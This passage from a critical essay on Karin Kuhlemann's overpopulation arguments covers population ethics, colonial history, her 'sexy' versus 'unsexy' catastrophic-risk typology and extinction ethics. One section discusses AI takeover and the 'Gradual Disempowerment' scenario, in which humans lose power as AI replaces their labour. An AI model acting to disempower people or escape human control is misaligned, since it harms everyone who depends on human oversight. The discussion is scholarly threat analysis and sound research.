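The result depends on the numbers in the example. If each child burdened the community by 8 instead of 20, all 1,000 families could have the child and each would be 2 better off. If children on balance benefit strangers, as some economists believe, people choosing freely will have too few. So the argument shows that free choices can produce the wrong population size. To show that they produce one that is too large, she again needs the evidence about resources from her 2018 article.

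The gain of 10 can also change. Bongaarts reports in *Can Family Planning Programs Reduce High Desired Family Size in Sub-Saharan Africa?* that between the early 1950s and the early 2000s, fertility fell from 5.9 to 2.3 births per woman in Latin America and from 5.7 to 2.4 in Asia. The Asian figure includes China and its one-child policy, so Latin America is the better test. Many people there came to want smaller families, so they did not have to give up large ones for the common good. This is strong evidence against Kuhlemann's remark about coercive constraints.

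The fall in fertility does not show that an invisible hand guides individual choices towards a stable population. Many governments in those decades treated population growth as a problem and paid for family planning, so the decline was not due to individual choices alone. Fertility can also keep falling below the level that would hold the population steady, as it has in South Korea, so free choices can lead to too few births as well as too many.

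Kuhlemann also argues that anyone who believes in the demographic invisible hand has a reason to want population growth discussed. Suppose people really were wise and generous enough to choose the family size that is best for everyone. They would still need to know what population growth does, and a taboo keeps them from learning it. This argument holds even for a reader who doubts that the world is overpopulated. Bajaj and colleagues add that it is condescending to spare women the information.

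### Unequal consumption

Fletcher accepts that endless growth in human numbers would eventually make the Earth unlivable for most species, and that some places need active support for women's reproductive freedom. His main objection is that population should still be the last issue anyone raises about sustainability, because the people whose numbers are growing fastest consume very little, while a wealthy minority causes most of the damage now. He says writers on overpopulation admit this briefly, then move on to how much worse things would be if the poor lived like the rich. In his view, this shifts attention from a present injustice to a hypothetical future and makes inequality look like a form of conservation.

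A related worry is that focusing on population size can hide political causes. In Columbia Magazine's *Can We Talk About Overpopulation*, the population scientist Joel Cohen recalls that growers in Ethiopia were free to export alfalfa to Japan as cattle feed during the famines of the 1980s, which he doesn't think were a population problem.

Kuhlemann replies that lower consumption can only be part of the answer, and that stretching scarce resources over more people does not help the poor. Patrick Hassan, whose article David Samways summarises in *The Journal of Population and Sustainability* (2025), develops the point. Hassan argues that if population may not be mentioned, changes in consumption or technology have to make up for every additional person. If technology falls short, poor countries will have to stay poorer than they need to be, which does not advance the anti-colonial cause.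 Samways also cites an estimate that even with radical reforms, the planet could provide an equally good life for only seven billion people.

Hassan's reply shows that population belongs in the calculation, but not that it should come first. Fletcher is more convincing about priorities on climate, because lower fertility acts so slowly, but has a weaker case on farmland and wildlife.

Kuhlemann is less convincing against examples like Cohen's. She says that overpopulation, as a systemic problem, "lends itself to endless reinterpretation as something else". That may be so, but sometimes the problem really is something else, and she gives no test for telling when.

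### Racism and colonial history

The objection from history can be made without accusing anyone of racism today. In 1966, when drought threatened 77 million Indians with famine, President Lyndon Johnson told Indian officials that the United States would hold back wheat unless India modernised its farming and did more about family planning. India fitted more women with intrauterine devices, and some of the devices caused serious infections. A rich country had used hunger to influence how many children poor women had. Kallis thinks the danger lies partly in the concept itself, because people who think of others as a number of bodies see them as a state does, as something to manage, and usually think there are too many of other people rather than of themselves.

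Kuhlemann answers that racists and nationalists have usually wanted more births, at least from their own group. She finds it ironic that critics accuse campaigners for smaller families of a "eugenics" plot when the campaigners' pronatalist opponents were the ones with racist programmes. Her argument has some merit, but by her own account those nationalists often discouraged minorities and the urban poor from having children, so a policy of fewer births can also be racist. Samways, who favours action on population, acknowledges that the history of such action includes coercion, racism, eugenics and imperialism.

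Hassan gives a better reply when he calls it a genetic fallacy to condemn a voluntary programme because earlier ones were colonial and manipulative. (Kuhlemann would commit the same fallacy if she rejected growthism because of its origins.) He is right about the logic, but the past is also evidence of what officials do when they have targets to meet. After Cairo, India announced that it had banned family-planning targets. Months later, Finkle and a colleague obtained the new population policy of Andhra Pradesh, a state of more than 66 million people, and found several kinds of target in it.

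A campaign against births exposes poor women to a risk of coercion. Kuhlemann especially ought to take this seriously, because exposing them to it is "risking" in her own sense of the word. She weighs the risks that parents impose on everyone else, but does not weigh this one in this chapter. Kallis asks anyone who wants a smaller population to say exactly which measures they have in mind, and Kuhlemann would need to list hers to begin weighing the risk.

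## Sexy and unsexy catastrophic risks

Kuhlemann uses the taboo and the growthist memeplex to explain why politicians and the public say so little about population. Neither really explains why people who study catastrophes also neglect it. *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, her 2019 essay, addresses that question. In its abstract, she proposes that many of the risks people regard as existential are "sexy", while certain other catastrophic risks are comparatively unsexy. She considers overpopulation the most unsexy of all.

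Nathaniel Cooke summarises the essay in an introduction to risk studies for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. He lists three pairs of features:

- Neat or messy: a sexy risk has an obvious academic home, as asteroids have in astronomy. An unsexy risk crosses disciplines, and no existing institution deals with that sort of thing.
- Sudden or gradual: a sexy risk strikes within hours, or at most a few years. An unsexy risk builds up, often as hidden damage to things that everyone shares.
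- Technology or behaviour: in a sexy risk, advanced technology is the cause, the only remedy, or both. An unsexy risk comes mainly from how people behave, and preventing it may take radical social change.

The third pair explains how an asteroid can count as technological although nobody built it: only advanced technology could turn it aside. Applied to four cases, the features look like this:

| | Asteroid strike | Pandemic | Climate change | Overpopulation |
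|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of study | Astronomy | Epidemiology, pathology, medicine | Climate science, economics, politics and others | Demography, ecology, economics, ethics and others |
| Onset | Hours | Weeks to a few years | Decades | Generations |
| Technology | The only remedy | Vaccines as remedy, laboratories as a possible cause | Both cause and partial remedy | Contraception as partial remedy |
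| Behaviour | Almost irrelevant | Affects the spread | A main driver | The main driver |
| Kuhlemann's type | Sexy | Sexy | Unsexy | Unsexy |

The asteroid fits almost perfectly, but the other three are mixed. A pandemic spreads through ordinary contact, and climate change has a large science of its own. Even overpopulation has a technological remedy in modern birth control, which Kuhlemann calls "a real triumph of technology" in HuffPost UK's *We Can't Tackle Overpopulation When The Time Comes*. Three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, and her two types cover only two. The typology works better as a scale, and Kuhlemann would probably accept this, since she uses the word "comparatively".

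### Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit

The title of the essay names three causes of neglect. Complexity leads to neglect because no single field covers the whole problem. Someone funding an asteroid survey knows which scientists to contact, but studying overpopulation requires demographers, soil scientists, economists and lawyers, each of whom knows one part of it. According to Cooke's summary, unsexy risks are hard to study, communicate and fund. Complexity also makes them easy to relabel. In the summary of her Cambridge talk, Kuhlemann says that people neglect unsexy risks, play them down or re-characterise them as something else. For example, a climatologist may attribute a food shortage to drought, while a political scientist may attribute the same shortage to bad government.

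Creeping normalcy is Jared Diamond's term for the way people accept a large change as normal because it happens in small steps. Kuhlemann's HuffPost UK essay has a good example, although she uses it to make a point about food. She cites an estimate by the UN's food agency that soil erosion reduces crop yields by 0.3% a year. At that rate, a field that yields 100 sacks this year will yield 99.7 next year, a drop too small for a farmer to notice among the effects of the weather, and about 90.6 after 33 years. A farmer who compares each harvest with the last one never sees a worrying loss, and his children will take the lower yield as their starting point.

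Kuhlemann uses "conceit" to mean overconfidence in human powers, which she also calls "a hubris-laden failure of imagination". Her HuffPost UK essay contrasts two stories. In the first, humans are exceptional and can invent their way out of any shortage. Even the disasters in this story are flattering, because humanity causes them by being "too smart for its own good" and building something it cannot control. In the second, humans are still animals, and their numbers have grown like those of any mammal that has escaped its predators.

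She also cites general weaknesses in how people reason. They judge probabilities badly and find it hard to care about those who live far away or are not yet born. She thinks these weaknesses, together with ignorance of how much people depend on nature, produce what the philosopher Günther Anders called "apocalyptic blindness". But the same weaknesses should lead people to neglect sexy risks too, since most of the people whom extinction would affect are also unborn. Complexity and creep better explain why unsexy risks get less attention, because they belong mainly to those risks.

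### What researchers actually study

If Kuhlemann is right, catastrophe researchers will have written much more about sexy risks than unsexy ones. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) partly test this in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched a large database for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", found 3,437, and sorted the relevant ones into ten clusters by the references they shared. Artificial intelligence had the most papers, with climate change a close second. There was no cluster for population or nuclear war.

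Kuhlemann would expect AI to rank first and population to be absent. She would not expect climate change to rank so high, or nuclear war to have no cluster, since nuclear weapons are on her list of exciting dangers. But the search could find only documents that use one of the two phrases. Demographers and people who study nuclear strategy have their own vocabularies, so a missing cluster doesn't mean that nobody studies the subject.

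Kuhlemann could reply that climate change gets attention while its worst outcomes do not. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, make just this argument. They report that the UN climate panel's assessments mention warming of 3°C or more too rarely, given how likely and how harmful it is. They give four reasons:

- The Paris Agreement drew research towards its targets of 1.5°C and 2°C.
- Extreme warming is harder to study.
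- Climate scientists, under attack from the fossil-fuel industry, have learned to be cautious and undramatic.
- Many people fear that talk of extremes will make the public give up.

This saves her claim that climate catastrophe is neglected, but it barely supports her explanation of why. Only the second reason resembles complexity. The third and fourth count against her theory, since in both, people avoid the most dramatic part of a subject because it is dramatic.

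Sexy risks can be neglected too. In *Catastrophes of the 21st Century*, Pielke partly blames the United States' unpreparedness for COVID-19 on a lack of attention to pandemic planning. Jehn and colleagues found that the number of papers on pandemics increased in 2020, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed the same. Recent experience seems to affect how much attention a risk gets at least as much as how well the risk would suit a film.

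Cooke remarks that the vast majority of scholars in the field do not take overpopulation, Kuhlemann's main example, seriously. He is otherwise sympathetic, and thinks that evaluations of catastrophic risk may well favour the sexy kind. So a reader can accept the typology and reject overpopulation as its best illustration. Kuhlemann may see the field's lack of interest as another case of neglect, but researchers may have considered the risk and judged it small. If every dismissal counts as evidence of bias, nothing researchers say could count against her view.

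The neglect of a risk matters only once there is separate evidence that the risk is serious, because people also ignore risks that deserve to be ignored. If two risks are equally serious and equally easy to reduce, another researcher will probably achieve more on the one that few people study. For population, the evidence of seriousness has to come from the figures on soil, water and fisheries in Kuhlemann's 2018 article.

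### Whether extinction is worse in kind

Many researchers would defend their interest in extinction on moral grounds. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that nobody could learn from the failure and do better next time.

Kuhlemann questions whether this makes existential risks dramatically more pressing, and in her Cambridge talk she says that unsexy risks may be far more urgent than some or all sexy ones. An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people this century, and a slow collapse of farming has a 10% chance of killing 800 million. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 for the asteroid and 80 million for the collapse, so the collapse is 10,000 times worse. Now suppose that extinction would also prevent 10 million billion future lives, and that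 each of these counts as a loss. The expected loss from the asteroid rises to about 10 billion lives, which makes it about 125 times worse than the collapse.

The answer therefore depends mostly on whether a life that never begins is a loss. The interest theory of rights that Kuhlemann uses in her dissertation gives her a reason to think it isn't, since someone who never exists has no interests that a duty could protect. Most people who prioritise preventing extinction think it is a loss. Whether a risk would make a good film does not settle this disagreement.

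The concept of existential risk contains a value judgement, because anyone who defines it has to decide how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) avoid the term for this reason in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. Beard and Kemp would also ask how much climate change adds to the overall danger in combination with other threats, instead of whether it "is" an existential risk.

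That approach helps Kuhlemann, because overpopulation would not have to kill everyone by itself. A world short of food and water might cope worse with a war or a pandemic. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* also offers her some support from the other side of the argument. It says that people generally underestimate the costs of extinction, but also that they have neglected the small chance of a collapse of the global ecosystem. Someone who cares above all about extinction may thus have good reason to study slow damage to nature. How much population growth adds to the danger still needs to be estimated.

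### Sudden and gradual risks from AI

Kuhlemann has written very little about AI. Cooke's summary lists hostile takeover by an AI among the sexy risks and places it in the fields of computer science, neuroscience and philosophy. In the HuffPost UK essay, Kuhlemann mentions "God-like AI that runs amok" in a list with killer robots and engineered pandemics. Her 2018 article treats AI only as a threat to jobs, which could make it harder for governments to cover their spending. None of these sources contains an argument about how likely a takeover is.

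AI is still a useful test of her typology, because researchers now describe a slow AI catastrophe as well as a sudden one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Wages have made up about 60% of the United States' national income for over a century, and workers spend them on what they want. If AI does most of the work, that money stops flowing to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that replace people with AI, and the winners can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in their favour. People could permanently lose the power to influence what happens to them, and might even die out, without any AI plotting against them.

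This scenario is messy enough that Kulveit and colleagues call for help from economics, political science, sociology and anthropology, among other fields. It is also gradual, and good economic figures may hide it. Kuhlemann makes a similar point about someone who spends their £1,000 for the month in one weekend and feels rich for two days. The third pair of features doesn't classify this scenario clearly, because it involves both technology and behaviour. AI is the cause, but it does the damage because competition drives ordinary people and firms to adopt it.

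The scenario is largely unsexy but existential, so it also separates how a risk arrives from how bad it is. This is consistent with Kuhlemann's abstract, where she says only that "many" existential risks are sexy, but it means that a researcher can prioritize extinction risks and still study slow social change.

Her prediction of neglect has some support here. Kulveit and colleagues say most work on existential risk from AI has addressed deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover. One developer's safety rules, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), cover a risk only if the developer can trace a causal pathway to it and define a scenario to simulate. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The first requirement favours neat risks, and the second favours sudden ones, though it would also cover a slow harm that nobody could undo. A developer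 alone could do little about gradual loss of control anyway. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work would lie downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs.

But the neglect did not last long. By August 2026 there were enough gradual scenarios for *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) to treat them as a new class and criticise two in detail. Researchers can evidently start paying attention to a messy, slow risk within a few years, at least when it involves an exciting technology.

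### Hazards and vulnerabilities

Arnscheidt and colleagues share Kuhlemann's view that researchers have paid too much attention to single dramatic events, but they divide every catastrophe into parts rather than sorting risks into two types. A hazard is the event or process that sets off the catastrophe, a vulnerability is whatever makes society easy to hurt, and amplification is how the damage spreads. They add latent risk, which becomes active only in certain future conditions, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe.

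An asteroid is about as sexy as a hazard can be, but the number of people killed by a strike would also depend on slow, dull, social matters, such as how many countries rely on the same few grains and whether governments ban food exports when harvests fail. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain how connections between countries can make things worse by comparing them to a hundred ladders against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

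On this view, "sexy" and "unsexy" describe parts of a catastrophe better than whole catastrophes. Cooke makes the related complaint that Kuhlemann applies "risk" to a very mixed group of things, and that "threats" might have been a better word. The newer work supports Kuhlemann's claim that slow social causes matter, but does not single out population. Arnscheidt and colleagues name three sources of growing vulnerability: closer connections, less diversity and greater dependence on technology. Population could fit into their account through the scale of human activity, which they mention as one of the trends behind modern crises.

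Arnscheidt and colleagues also divide responsibility differently. Seventy-eight fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide people have emitted, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. They accept that billions of people create the demand for energy, but stress that these people's choices are constrained. "Ordinary behaviour" is too simple a description of what drives climate change if a few companies decide so much of what is available.

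### Overpopulation as a pattern of risking

At the end of the essay, Kuhlemann tentatively recasts overpopulation as a "pattern of risking", something that people do to one another. In her 2018 article, she treats it as a state of affairs.

The change helps her argument. If overpopulation were wrong only because it causes famine, critics could tell her to wait and see whether the famine comes. In the HuffPost UK essay, she writes that things may turn out all right, but that this would not justify what people are doing now. She makes a similar point about the overdrawn bank account in the 2018 article, where the withdrawals are still unsustainable even if interest rates might rise one day.

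It is harder to say who is responsible for the wrong, because no single birth adds much to the danger. Kuhlemann answered in 2018 by quoting the Polish writer Stanisław Jerzy Lec's remark that no snowflake in an avalanche ever feels responsible, and added that everyone is responsible. She includes people without children, because they also consume and help decide which ideas survive.

This makes everyone responsible, but clearly not equally, and she needs some way to measure each person's share. If the measure is the danger each person adds, a childless man who flies every week may well add more than a poor farmer with six children. The pattern would then involve consumption as much as births.
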